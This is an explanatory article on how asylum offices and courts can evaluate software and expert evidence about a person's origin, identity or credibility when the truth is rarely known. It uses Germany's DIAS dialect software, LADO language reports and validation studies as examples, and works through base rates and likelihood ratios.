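# Judging machine-generated evidence about a person's origin, identity or credibility when the truth is rarely known

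## What is machine-generated evidence about a person, and why is it hard to check?

Machine-generated evidence about a person is software output about someone's origin, identity or honesty that an official or a judge considers when deciding that person's case. Asylum offices and criminal courts both receive it. Like expert evidence, it goes beyond what an ordinary witness saw or heard, but a program produces the conclusion, and often nobody present can explain how.

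Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), for example, has run dialect recognition software called DIAS since 2017 on asylum applicants who have no valid identity papers. According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), a staff member dials an in-house number and asks the applicant to describe a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of the dialects it covers and reports how probable each one is. A typical result might read 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine Arabic, 5% Maghrebi Arabic.

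Suppose the applicant behind that result had told the office she grew up in Damascus, where people speak Levantine Arabic. The officer would struggle to find out whether the report was wrong. He has no passport to look at, which is why the software was used. He can ask her about streets and schools in Damascus, but her answers are more testimony from the person he doubts. He can order a separate language report, as BAMF (2022) confirmed in reply to a freedom of information request, but that gives him only a second opinion about her speech. He still lacks the ground truth, the fact the system is meant to identify, which here is where she grew up.

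The German government wrote that these results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's stated origin and only help officers choose their questions, in an answer to a parliamentary question printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026). But dialect is often the only reliable information about origin that the office has apart from the applicant's own statements, as Verfassungsblog points out, so the results may still decide the matter. The yearly figures in the government's answer add up to 83,127 uses of the software between the start of 2022 and the end of October 2026.

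### Claims about origin, identity and credibility

Software output about a person can make three kinds of claim, and they differ in what would count as the right answer.

The dialect report is an example of a claim about origin, or where someone comes from. Strictly, speech is evidence of where a person was socialised. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, stresses that refugee law is instead concerned with nationality, which is a legal status. An Iraqi citizen who grew up in Damascus may well speak Levantine Arabic, so a report that correctly identified her dialect would be misleading about her citizenship.

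A claim about identity concerns which individual someone is. One example is a face recognition program's match between a suspect's photograph and a still from a security camera. This kind of claim at least has a definite right answer, since the two pictures either show the same person or they don't, and a fingerprint sometimes shows which is true.

A claim about credibility concerns whether someone is telling the truth. For example, a program might score an interviewee's voice or facial movements for signs of deception. The score's accuracy depends on what the person believed while speaking, because a false statement made in good faith is not a lie.

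The dialect report is meant to indicate an applicant's origin, but according to Verfassungsblog it also gives the BAMF a first indication of whether her account is credible. A mistake about her pronunciation can therefore lead the BAMF to doubt her honesty.

### Output with an expert and output alone

A linguist may run a program, compare its output with her own analysis and defend her conclusion under questioning, or someone may give the decision-maker the same output without any expert analysis.

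This difference matters a lot in US federal courts, which distinguish between the admissibility of evidence and its weight. Admissibility is whether a court may consider the evidence, and weight is how much it counts once considered. Under Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, admissibility depends on reliable methods reliably applied. Judges assess those methods with the Daubert test, whose factors include the known or potential error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, says Rule 702 covers AI output when a testifying expert relies on it, but does not clearly cover output presented without an expert. Its example is face recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

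To address this, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It redrafted the proposal in May 2026 after mixed public comments, but chose to consult technology experts before asking for comments again. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin illustrates the remaining gap in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), noting that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

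The German dialect report normally comes without an expert. The officer who reads it in the file has had no proper training in how the software works or where its limits lie, according to Verfassungsblog. Manzotti writes that outside linguists analyse a new, longer recording only in very exceptional cases. An expert would make the report easier to question but would still not know where the applicant grew up.

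### Why the true answer is missing

Documents usually establish a person's origin and identity, but in these cases they are missing. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) gives the ordinary reasons: people lose their papers while fleeing, somebody confiscates or destroys them, or no authority ever issued any. The BAMF uses its DIAS software where papers are missing or look suspicious, so applicants whose passports could confirm or contradict its results mostly never take the test. Trying the software on people with good passports would be worthwhile, but they may come from different regions or have had more schooling, so the results might not hold for applicants without papers.

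Claims about credibility are hard to check because they concern a mental state. Suppose an office later learns that an applicant gave the wrong year of birth. She may have lied, misremembered, or come from a village where nobody keeps track of birthdays. No document records which is true, and even a confession isn't conclusive, since people sometimes confess to things they didn't do.

Machine-generated evidence is rarely checked afterwards, even when checking would be easy. The British Home Office uses generative AI to summarise asylum cases, and officials can compare each summary with the original file. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. In Germany, a technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the DIAS software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in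 June 2026. Verfassungsblog also found no pending court cases in which judges were examining the software.

The decision itself can also prevent anyone from learning the truth. After the office refuses an applicant, she may leave the country or stay without papers, and her origin is rarely established. Occasionally a consulate recognises a refused applicant as one of its nationals and issues a travel document. That would be a real check on nationality if someone told the people who run the software. Successful claims also tend to go unchecked afterwards, because the office has little reason to reopen them.

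A refusal can make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose an officer reads "85% Gulf", disbelieves the applicant and records that she does not come from Syria. Anyone who later compares the software's results with the office's decisions will count her case as a success for the software, even if she grew up in Damascus.

### The terms for measuring error

The officer's entry in that example is a label, which is the answer that a data set records as true for one case. A label may be wrong, and a study that relies on wrong labels will measure accuracy incorrectly.

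Validation means testing how often a method is right under conditions like those in which it is used. The most direct way is a known-answer test, in which the testers know the true answers but the person or system being tested does not. Most factories can easily run such tests, so a factory is a good example for explaining the remaining terms.

Suppose a scanner looks for faulty light bulbs, and an engineer can check any result by screwing the bulb into a socket. Out of 2,000 bulbs, 100 are faulty, so the base rate, which is how common a feature is among the cases before testing, is 5%. The scanner flags 85 of the 100 faulty bulbs and misses 15, so its false negative rate, the share of cases with the feature that the method misses, is 15%. It also flags 285 of the 1,900 sound bulbs, so its false positive rate, the share of cases without the feature that the method flags, is 15% too. The scanner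 is right about 1,700 of the 2,000 bulbs, and the manufacturer can truthfully advertise it as 85% accurate.

The scanner flagged 370 bulbs, and only 85 of them are faulty, so the chance that a flagged bulb is faulty is 23%.

The odds rule gives the same answer without any counting of bulbs. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so one faulty bulb for every nineteen sound ones means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A faulty bulb has a probability of 0.85 of setting off the scanner and a sound bulb 0.15, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The rule is:

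prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The odds that a flagged bulb is faulty are 1/19 × 5.7, or about 0.30 to 1. That is a probability of 0.30 / 1.30, which is again 23%. The flag has raised the chance of a fault from 5% to 23%, so the bulb is still probably fine. If half of all the bulbs were faulty, the prior odds would be even and a flag would be right 85% of the time. With this scanner, that is the only base rate at which "85% accurate" also means that a flagged bulb is 85% likely to be faulty.

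### What an 85% figure leaves open

The figure of 85% appears twice in the German case, with two different meanings. In the example report, it is the probability that the software, DIAS, assigns to Gulf Arabic for a single recording. An officer can take that figure at face value only if DIAS is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it states match how often it turns out to be right. Among a hundred reports with a top figure of 85%, about 85 would then be correct. Checking this would require knowing the true dialect of all hundred speakers.

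The other 85% is a recognition rate, the share of speech samples that the software classifies correctly. For *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*, Ozkul (2022) asked BAMF for the current error rate. BAMF answered that the recognition rate for the Arabic models was around 85% and that no "error rate" in the sense of the question existed.

Subtracting a test's recognition rate from 100% gives the share of wrong results among applicants only if the applicants resemble the speakers in the test, both in their mix of dialects and in the way they talk. Vallorani writes of a 15% margin of error, and Manzotti reads the 80% recognition rate that the government reported for Arabic dialects in 2017 as a wrong result for around 20% of applicants. These are reasonable first guesses, but people who come from border regions or have spent years in several countries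 may fit none of the models well. The overall rate is also an average, so it could combine a very good performance on one dialect with a poor one on another.

Even a rate that held exactly for applicants would not answer the officer's question, for the same reason as with the bulbs. For the woman who says she grew up in Damascus, the software gave 85% to Gulf Arabic and 10% to Levantine. If its percentages start from equal shares for every dialect and are well calibrated for such a mix, the likelihood ratio is 8.5 in favour of Gulf over Levantine. But if twenty applicants who say they are from Damascus speak Levantine for every one who speaks Gulf, the prior odds for Gulf are 1 to 20 and the posterior odds are 8.5 to 20. Leaving the other dialects aside, the chance that she speaks Gulf Arabic is then about 30%.

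So the printout would show "85% Gulf", but she would still be more likely to speak Levantine. The twenty-to-one ratio is invented for this example. An office that wanted a real ratio would probably have to take it from its own past decisions, and earlier dialect reports influenced some of those.

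## Why do linguists disagree about judging origin from speech?

The German officer could order a language report on the woman from Damascus, which would be based on a recording of her speech. Asylum offices have used this practice, usually called language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO), since 1993, long before DIAS existed. Since the early 2000s linguists have argued about who is qualified to do it. Some want academic specialists in the language, while others would have a native speaker listen under a linguist's supervision. Neither side has had many recordings of people whose real background it knew.

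### How analysts make a report

An office usually orders a report when it doubts an applicant's account or the applicant has no acceptable papers. The British government ordered one in about 5% of asylum cases and paid £350 for each, according to Home Office figures in Wilson (2016), *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*. Its suppliers were two Swedish companies, Sprakab and Verified. Sprakab wrote 40,000 reports in its first ten years, or about eleven a day.

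The work starts with an interview, which Matras (2025) describes in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*. An interviewer from one of the companies talks to the applicant remotely for about twenty minutes, asking about family, work, food and festivals but not the reasons for claiming asylum. The Dutch immigration service interviews people face to face for about an hour. Many answers are a single word, such as the name of a dish or a singer. An analyst can learn something about pronunciation from these answers, but hardly anything about how the person builds a sentence.

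The analyst then sorts what she hears in the recording into sounds, word forms, sentence structure, vocabulary and sometimes knowledge of local life. Suppose an applicant says he is from Daraa in southern Syria. In control recordings that Matras used, the speaker from Daraa said *ǧūʕān* for "hungry" and the speaker from Cairo said *gaʕān*. One word doesn't prove much, since the applicant may have picked up *gaʕān* from an Egyptian wife, so the analyst looks for several features that point to the same place. Finally, she chooses a phrase from a scale of certainty. A Dutch report may link a speaker "definitely" or only "possibly" to a speech community.

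The office usually wants to know whether the applicant's speech fits the place they named. Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019) call this task verification in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*. Sometimes, typically after a refusal, the office asks where the person does come from, a harder task that they call classification.

Agencies also differ in who analyses the speech. At Lingua, the Swiss government's language unit, and at De Taalstudio, a Dutch company, a linguist who specialises in the language normally writes the analysis. At Sprakab, Verified and the Dutch immigration service, a native speaker with in-house training listens, and the supervising linguist may not speak the language.

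### Speech, upbringing and nationality

People mostly learn to talk from the community they grow up in, or from several if the family moves. Even an analyst who identifies that community correctly may not be able to name the country, because many state borders divide dialect areas. For example, ethnic Armenians speak the same standard language in Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Hazaras speak the same variety of Dari in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

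Matras describes a young Kurdish man who said he came from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border. When he was eight, the civil war drove his family into a refugee camp in Iraq, where he later worked. Sprakab concluded that he spoke like someone from northern Iraq and that his claim was not plausible, partly because it heard no clear influence from Arabic. Its analyst came from Armenia, had never visited Syria and knew no Arabic. Linguists who reviewed the recording for his appeal found several Arabic loanwords. He also said "my mother" in a way more typical of Syria, and switched between the Syrian and Iraqi forms of "she said".

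That mixture is what one would expect from his story, but some people from the Iraqi side who had spent years among Syrian neighbours in a camp might talk in a similar way. The tribunal accepted his account, which gives the case a label but doesn't prove the account is true.

### The 2004 Guidelines

The Language and National Origin Group, a group of linguists, wrote its *Guidelines for the use of language analysis* (2004) because its members were worried about the quality of early reports. One member, Diana Eades, had reviewed 58 Australian asylum cases from 2000 to 2002 with colleagues. According to Wilson, they found that the language evidence often rested on "folk knowledge", with vague wording and few examples. They saw only the case reports, so the original analyses may have been better than they appeared.

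Nineteen linguists in six countries signed the Guidelines after ten months of discussion by email. The Guidelines were meant mainly for governments, lawyers and others outside linguistics who needed to tell a competent report from a bad one. At least half of the signatories had first-hand experience of asylum or other forensic work, according to *LADO Guidelines*, a web page of the Language and Asylum Research Group (LARG), which continues the original group's work. Wilson thinks they had very little direct experience of LADO itself. Twelve linguistic associations have since endorsed the Guidelines.

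On borders, the group advised analysts to say in advance which features reliably separate the varieties spoken on each side, and to have a way to draw them out without leading the speaker. If no such features exist, or none turn up in the recording, the analyst should be prepared to conclude that language cannot help.

The advice on mixed speech is that an office cannot reasonably expect many applicants to stick to one language. In much of the world people use two or more varieties every day, often in the same conversation. It can be very hard to tell whether a Sierra Leonean's remark is in Krio, the country's creole, or in Sierra Leonean English, and the speaker may not separate the two. Applicants also drift towards an interpreter's dialect, and their own may have changed since they left home.

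The group wanted analysts to express certainty only in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", not as percentages, because this sort of analysis does not produce the statistics to justify a percentage. The rule is sensible when there is no data, but it leaves readers of a report unable to tell how often "highly likely" turns out to be right. Someone could count that as easily as they could check a percentage.

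The clauses on expertise caused most of the disagreement. Clause 3 reserves the judgement for qualified linguists with up-to-date knowledge of both linguistics and the language in question, which they might show through higher degrees and peer-reviewed publications. Clause 7 adds that native speakers have a different expertise from linguists. The group compared them to a fine tennis player who cannot analyse the muscle and joint movements behind a stroke. A person may speak a language perfectly and still be unable to compare it with a neighbouring dialect.

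### The phoneticians' case for native listeners

Forensic phoneticians, who analyse voices for police and courts, reacted badly to clause 7. In *Phonetic degrees of freedom*, Nolan reports an assurance that the clause was meant only to stop untrained speakers from being the main or only judges. Some of his colleagues nevertheless read it as discouraging any role for native speakers.

In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA) passed a resolution that recognised two ways of working. Either linguists guide and supervise trained native speakers, or a linguist with in-depth research knowledge of the language does the analysis. LARG points out that the working group behind the resolution had a practical interest in the outcome. Its chair, Tina Cambier-Langeveld, ran the Dutch immigration service's language bureau, and one of the other three members sat on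 Verified's advisory board.

Nolan argues that a written description can capture only part of a voice. Two languages may share a sound that phoneticians write with the same symbol, such as the retroflex stop (a consonant like *t* or *d* made with the tongue curled back), but measurements show that their speakers produce it slightly differently. Children pick up these differences from the people around them, and grammars leave them out. Nolan therefore reverses the tennis comparison. A linguist's description doesn't cover the muscles and joints either, and is closer to a commentator calling out "serve" and "backhand", while a native listener may notice the finer detail. Throughout history, people have relied on speech to judge who is "one of us".

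Nolan admits that nobody has shown how much this judgement depends on such fine detail. He thinks native speakers should have the benefit of the doubt until someone proves otherwise. But a listener who is very good at hearing that someone is "not one of us" might also react to speech that has changed during ten years in a camp abroad, or to an applicant who copies the interpreter's speech out of politeness.

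Foulkes and colleagues rely more on experience from criminal cases. In the 1970s Yorkshire police received a tape from a man who seemed to be the serial killer they were hunting. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed his accent in Sunderland, then asked local people for their reactions and narrowed the location to the northern suburbs. When police caught the hoaxer in 2005, he was living within two miles of the area Ellis had picked.

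The same authors describe a harder case, a man who had lived in Britain under a dead child's name and called himself Lord Buckingham. They found no good evidence that he was Australian, South African or Eastern European, which were the theories at the time. Working out where he did come from was much more difficult, even for a team of very experienced linguists who were all native English speakers. Most of them leaned towards the United States, and days later his sister in Florida recognised his photograph. Both results are impressive, and in each case the truth came out independently. But practitioners chose to write about these two cases, and nobody has published a list of the profiles that went wrong.

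Linguists also disagree about supervision. IAFPA's code of practice requires members to form an independent view before adopting someone else's suggestions. LARG notes that critics think the team method breaks this rule, since a linguist who does not know Somali can hardly form an independent view of a Somali speaker's accent.

Foulkes and colleagues respond by describing a Ghanaian drugs case in which they worked with a linguist who spoke Twi. He drafted the transcript, then they listened together in short sections and discussed every syllable that only some of them heard. One hour of tape took around 200 hours. This seems a good way to check a colleague's hearing, but the companies have much less time. Verified had three working days to deliver a full report to the British government when the analysis supported the claim, and five when it didn't.

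### Eight cases in which the truth came out

In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted amnesty to a group of asylum seekers whom the state had refused. Some could then register under their real identity, even if it differed from the one they had claimed. This let the immigration service compare its old language reports with the new information in 124 cases. In eight of these, an outside expert had also written a report on the applicant. Cambier-Langeveld (2010) published the comparison in *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis*.

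The service's own analyses came from a trained native speaker under a linguist's supervision. Six counter-experts wrote the other eight reports. Five of them were linguists who did not speak the language natively, and one was both a linguist and a native speaker. Wilson's summary of the results comes to this:

| Claimed origin | Origin established later | Dutch service's analysis | Counter-expert's report |
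|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Not South Sudan; Nigeria | Plausibly grew up in Sudan |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone; features of Nigerian Pidgin |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Not Sierra Leone; Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
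| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Not Sierra Leone; possibly Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Definitely not Saudi Arabia; definitely Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |
| Azerbaijan (near Karabakh) | Armenia | Definitely Armenia | Hardly any doubt: Karabakh area |

The Dutch service correctly rejected the claimed origin every time. It also named the true country in six cases, but it was wrong about the Jordanian despite using the word "definitely". The only counter-expert who correctly rejected a claim was the linguist who was also a native speaker. Two others said that nobody could tell. The remaining five reports supported a false claim or at least allowed that it could be true.

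Cambier-Langeveld concluded that a proper analysis needs native competence as well as linguistic expertise. More broadly, she concluded that only testing can reveal an analyst's ability to judge origin, and that nobody can infer it from a degree, a mother tongue or a confident manner.

Helen Fraser, who signed the Guidelines, replied in *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* (2011) that the cases did not count against the Guidelines, because the counter-experts who wrote the eight reports did not meet their requirements. One, for example, was identified only as a professor of Armenian studies. Cambier-Langeveld later answered that all six counter-experts had training in linguistics, and that one of them, who wrote two of the reports, had played a "key role" in the group behind the Guidelines. Wilson says that an outsider can't settle the point without names and qualifications.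 If Fraser is right, the asylum seekers' side had been hiring people who fell short of the standard that many linguists were recommending.

Maaike Verrips, another signatory and the director of De Taalstudio, raised a different objection in *LADO and the pressure to draw strong conclusions* (2011). She argued that the important question is how reliable the results of an expert's methods are, not whether the expert is flawless. Even a good method sometimes fails, and eight correct results in a row can come from a bad one. She also pointed out that every applicant in the data had made a false claim that the service had already caught.

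This second point seriously weakens the Dutch score. Applicants usually hire a counter-expert after an analysis has gone against them, so the service had probably rejected the applicant's claim in nearly every case that could enter the comparison. The amnesty then brought out people whose claims had been false. After both filters, the service could hardly have scored less than eight out of eight, which an analyst who rejected everyone without listening would also have got.

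The wider set has much the same problem. The service later gave Wilson 122 of its recordings, and the established origin matched the claim in only nine of them, so rejecting every claim would have been right 93% of the time. The 113 false claims can give a fairly good estimate of how often a method accepts a false claim (the false negative rate). But only the nine true claims can be used to estimate how often it rejects a true one (the false positive rate), and nine is too few. Even a perfect score on them would not rule out a method that rejects a quarter of truthful applicants, since such a method would judge all nine correctly about one time in thirteen.

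The labels are less of a concern. Cambier-Langeveld considered the later identities clear beyond reasonable doubt, and people with permission to stay had little reason to invent a new identity. However, Wilson notes that it is unclear whether anybody investigated these identities further.

So we can't calculate an error rate for either method from the eight cases. We also can't tell whether being a native speaker made the difference, since only one counter-expert was a native speaker, and that person wrote a single report. The cases do show that both academically trained linguists and the Dutch service can be wrong about origin and still sound sure.

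In the Karabakh cases, two of the counter-experts concluded that it was impossible to say where the speaker was from, which is roughly what the Guidelines recommend when the same language is spoken on both sides of a border. The native speakers correctly said "Armenia". They may have heard something that the linguists could not, or they might have said the same about an Armenian who really had grown up in Karabakh. The eight cases don't include such a person, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

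### The listening tests at York

In 2009, Wilson ran an experiment at the University of York with speakers of known origin, and published revised results with Paul Foulkes in 2011. The short recordings featured seven people speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria. The 42 listeners rated how probable it was that each speaker was using Ghanaian English, choosing from five answers that included "unsure".

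The four groups of listeners were Ghanaians without any training in linguistics, British linguistics undergraduates, academic phoneticians, and professional LADO analysts. Everyone except the Ghanaians received a three-page description of the Ghanaian accent. Excluding "unsure" answers, the Ghanaians were right 86% of the time, the phoneticians 81%, the undergraduates 68% and the LADO professionals 55%. The difference between the Ghanaians and the phoneticians was not statistically significant, but both groups did significantly better than the professionals.

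The test was unlike the professionals' usual work, which may help explain why their result looks so bad. They had short clips of an accent none of them had expertise in, and some could not consult a native speaker as they normally would. At least one commented only on intonation, so the phonetic notes may not have helped everyone much.

Five of the seven voices were Ghanaian, so a listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have scored 71%, better than both the undergraduates and the professionals. Every group was more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian, and this tendency was strongest among the professionals. There were only two Nigerian voices, so one good mimic or unusual speaker could have produced much of this pattern.

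Confidence did not predict accuracy. The Ghanaians were the group most likely to choose the strongest answers, while the phoneticians and students more often said they were unsure. The two most accurate groups, the Ghanaians and the academics, also made mistakes on different recordings. On one recording, 44% of the Ghanaians and 10% of the academics were wrong, while on another, 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the academics were. Wilson takes this as a sign that the groups were listening for different things, so a team of both might catch errors that either would make alone. This is the best experimental argument so far for combining them, although the experiment did not test any teams.

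A later and larger York study, *A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English* (Gombe, 2021), recorded 60 Nigerians who spoke English with Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri or Yoruba accents. It tested how well 80 Nigerians without linguistic training, 25 Nigerian linguists, 13 UK-based phoneticians and an accent recognition program called Y-ACCDIST could identify the accents. Native speakers were significantly more accurate at identifying their own group's accent, whether or not they were linguists. The phoneticians and the program did best with Yoruba English, which has well-known features such as dropping or adding an *h*. Gombe suggests that an outside linguist may be more reliable when an accent has stereotypes of this kind.

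Both experiments fit Nolan's view that growing up with an accent gives a listener an ability that training does not easily replace. Neither included a speaker who was pretending to come from somewhere else or who had lived in three countries. People at a company like Verified often judge dialects from all over their home country, not only their own, so the advantage in Gombe's study may not apply to them.

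### The Lingua study

The Swiss agency Lingua tried to improve its reports without known answers to check them against. It commissioned outside researchers to read a large number of the reports. The researchers used the theory of language testing, a field where examiners have long had to justify making claims about a person based on a single performance. They wrote a checklist of the questions an analysis should address and the evidence and methods each question requires. Readers can use it to examine the quality of the evidence, then the interpretation, then the conclusion. Lingua turned the results into an internal handbook for its staff and experts.

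With a checklist like this, a reader should spot a report that infers a speaker's country from three words, but will miss a carefully argued report that is wrong, because the reader is judging the reasoning and does not know where the speaker grew up.

Lingua's recruitment has a similar limit. According to Wilson, candidates analyse recordings that the agency's experts have already dealt with, and Lingua looks at both their conclusions and their arguments. Candidates do well if they reach the same answer as the earlier expert, so someone who shared that expert's mistakes would also do well.

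### Syrian applicants in Britain

The dispute resumed over Syrian applicants. Verified became the British government's main contractor in 2015. Matras ran a consultancy at the University of Manchester that wrote counter-reports for several dozen appeals, and he attacked Verified's method in a 2018 article. Verified frames each analysis as a test of two hypotheses. One is that the applicant comes from the community they claim. The other comes from the client, Matras believes, and is the same for everyone with a given claim: Egypt for Syrians who speak Arabic, and Iraq for Syrians who speak Kurdish.

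Matras's main complaint is that two options are too few. For example, the word for "not" in a phrase like "not hungry" is *mu* in Syria and Iraq, and *miš* in Egypt, North Africa and the southern Levant. If the only choices are Syria and Egypt, an applicant who says *miš* counts as Egyptian, though he might be Palestinian. Matras would rather begin with every region that has *miš* and then look for a second feature, such as the Egyptian hard *g* where others say *j*. Egypt becomes very probable if the two occur together, but without the *g*, even fifty examples of *miš* do not establish Egyptian origin.

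He says Verified's reports often went wrong in this way. Verified assigned one man from Daraa to Cairo because he used a glottal stop that is common in cities all over the Levant and an *h* that people tend to keep in careful speech. For the man's appeal, linguists had him say over a hundred phrases and compared them with control recordings from both cities. His speech was much closer to the Daraa recordings. In another case, Verified counted it against a Kurdish speaker that he said *x* where it expected *xw*, though the company's own interviewer, who had grown up in Syria, used both sounds in one sentence.

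Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes answered Matras in 2020 together with Jim Hoskin, who has also written in defence of Verified's method. Verified's *Language analysis still under strain* (2020) quotes their main objections. They say that Matras in effect tests the evidence against a single hypothesis, the applicant's own story, which invites bias. They add that nobody can test the effect of secondary influences, such as a few years in another country, and that the applicant may have made them up. They also argue that his approach ignores the applicant's burden of proof, and that some counter-experts behave like witnesses for the defence.

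They also criticize the public database of Arabic and Kurdish recordings that Matras's team uses for comparison, because some samples come from people living in the UK and no place has more than two or three speakers. Matras concedes part of this, but replies that Verified relies on one native speaker for each hypothesis, usually someone who has lived in western Europe for a decade or more, and that outsiders can at least check the database.

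The likelihood ratio helps to show who is right about the hypotheses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of Egyptians, 90% of Palestinians and 10% of Syrians say *miš*. A speaker is then nine times as likely to say it if he is Egyptian or Palestinian as if he is Syrian. Between Egyptians and Palestinians the ratio is 1, so the word does not help to tell them apart. Verified's comparison can therefore be accurate and still lead an officer to the wrong country, if he takes "more Egyptian than Syrian" to mean "Egyptian".

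The critics are also partly right. An applicant who says he has lived in Syria, Egypt and Iraq has given an account that fits almost any mixture of linguistic forms. Speech that matches this account is weak evidence for it, because the same speech would be about as probable under several other accounts. It seems that analysts need rival hypotheses but should take them from the particular case. For the Kurdish man from the border village, they would compare a Syrian childhood followed by years in Iraq with a childhood spent entirely in Iraq.

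Matras does accept that some applicants imitate a dialect, and lists signs of it. Someone who has learned that Syrians say *mu* may put it before a verb, where a Syrian would use *ma*. Another sign is a change in speech between recordings. An applicant might use the Egyptian word for "tomato" soon after arriving and the Syrian one several years later. Such changes are a problem for counter-reports too, since they often depend on a new recording made long after the first, when the applicant has had time to practise.

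Matras reports that, as far as he knows, every appeal his team supported succeeded. Tribunals decide under their own rules of proof, so these successes are good evidence that Verified argued its cases badly but much weaker evidence of where the applicants grew up.

### What both camps accept, and a test for the rest

The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that speech reflects socialisation, not citizenship. Matras says that nobody, to his knowledge, has disputed the potential value of native speakers, and his own team included several with postgraduate degrees in linguistics. Foulkes and colleagues deny that being a linguist, even an eminent one, is enough. They endorse a remark by Peter Patrick, a signatory of the Guidelines, that the question is how to use native speakers' knowledge, not whether to use it. Fraser similarly wanted to stop setting "native speakers"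 against "linguists" and ask under what conditions a judgement is reliable enough for what is at stake.

Linguists still disagree about whether the person who signs a report must know the language, and about whether in-house training can turn a native speaker into an expert. Cambier-Langeveld (2011) calls the Dutch analysts "expert native speakers" and describes her own study of the service's results as the only validation research in the field until then. Foulkes and colleagues, who are sympathetic to her method, wrote in 2019 that no independent evidence had satisfactorily shown that any agency's approach was better than another's.

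A known-answer test could settle most of this disagreement. Each kind of team would analyse the same recordings in its usual way, without knowing where the speakers had grown up. The speakers would need to include many truthful claimants as well as false ones, with people from both sides of a disputed border and people who had moved as children. The organisers would count wrongful rejections separately from missed false claims, and check how often the conclusions given at each level of the certainty scale were right. One team should pair a specialist linguist with a native speaker, because both camps say they value that combination.

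Wilson tried to run a modest version with the Dutch recordings. In 2010, Verified, Sprakab, Lingua, De Taalstudio and the Dutch service all indicated that they were willing to take part in such research. Wilson sent them the details in 2012 and promised anonymity. One agency never replied, and another said the project did not match its research interests. Only one agreed to the study as planned, so Wilson called it off because there would be no other reports to compare with that agency's.

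## How accurate is software that identifies an asylum seeker's dialect?

The agencies that analyse speech by ear never carried out Wilson's comparison, and the German asylum office, BAMF, has not published a full test of its dialect software, DIAS, either. It has released recognition rates of 73% to 87%, mostly because members of parliament asked for them. How useful such a rate is to an officer depends partly on whose recordings BAMF tested and partly on how many applicants are telling the truth, which a test of the software cannot measure.

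### From the telephone to the printout

Manzotti traces the introduction of DIAS to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had won protection by posing as a Syrian. Among applicants with missing or suspicious papers, BAMF tests those over 14 who speak one of the languages the software covers. In 2021, 53% of the tests were on Syrians and 10% on Algerians. These figures come from an answer to parliament in August 2022, the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. (The Bundesregierung is Germany's federal government.)

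The test takes place when the applicant files the claim, before anyone has interviewed her about it. BAMF's instructions for the picture description call for at least two minutes of speech with as few breaks as possible. In the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018), members of parliament described a report based on a 57-second recording with only 25.7 seconds of speech. The government replied that it did not have that report and knew of no breaches of the instructions, but it named too little speech as a known source of error. BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) teaches staff to recognise poor recordings and repeat them.

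According to Verfassungsblog, DIAS then processes the recording with i-vectors, phoneme statistics and some analysis of syntax. BAMF has not explained how the software combines these methods, but the first two are standard.

An i-vector is a short list of numbers that summarises how a recording sounds. To get one, a program cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies. It compares the slices with a background model built from many speakers, which sorts such measurements into clusters, often a thousand or more, each with a centre. Any one speaker's slices lie slightly off those centres, perhaps because she pronounces a vowel further forward in the mouth. If we write all the centres as one long column of numbers, the method approximates her column like this:

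M = m + Tw

Here m is the column for the background model and M is the column for this recording. T is a fixed table, learned from training recordings, of the main ways recordings differ from one another. The i-vector is w, a few hundred numbers that give the size of each difference for this speaker. The program can then check which dialect's i-vectors are most like hers.

The differences in T come from the speaker's voice and the telephone line as well as her dialect, so the developers need a further step to separate out the dialect. That step works best when the training recordings of each dialect come from many people and many kinds of phone. If most of the Gulf recordings came from one telephone network, for example, the software could partly be recognising the network.

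Phoneme statistics are a simpler method. A program turns the recording into a string of speech sounds and counts how often each sound, or short sequence of sounds, occurs. A recording with many hard *g*'s and hardly any *j*'s fits the counts for Egyptian Arabic better than those for Levantine.

Finally, the software, a licensed product called Nuance Speech Suite, converts the scores into percentages, and the report goes into the applicant's file. If the speech seems to be something else, the report reads "other language" or "other dialect", according to the German government's 2023 *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.
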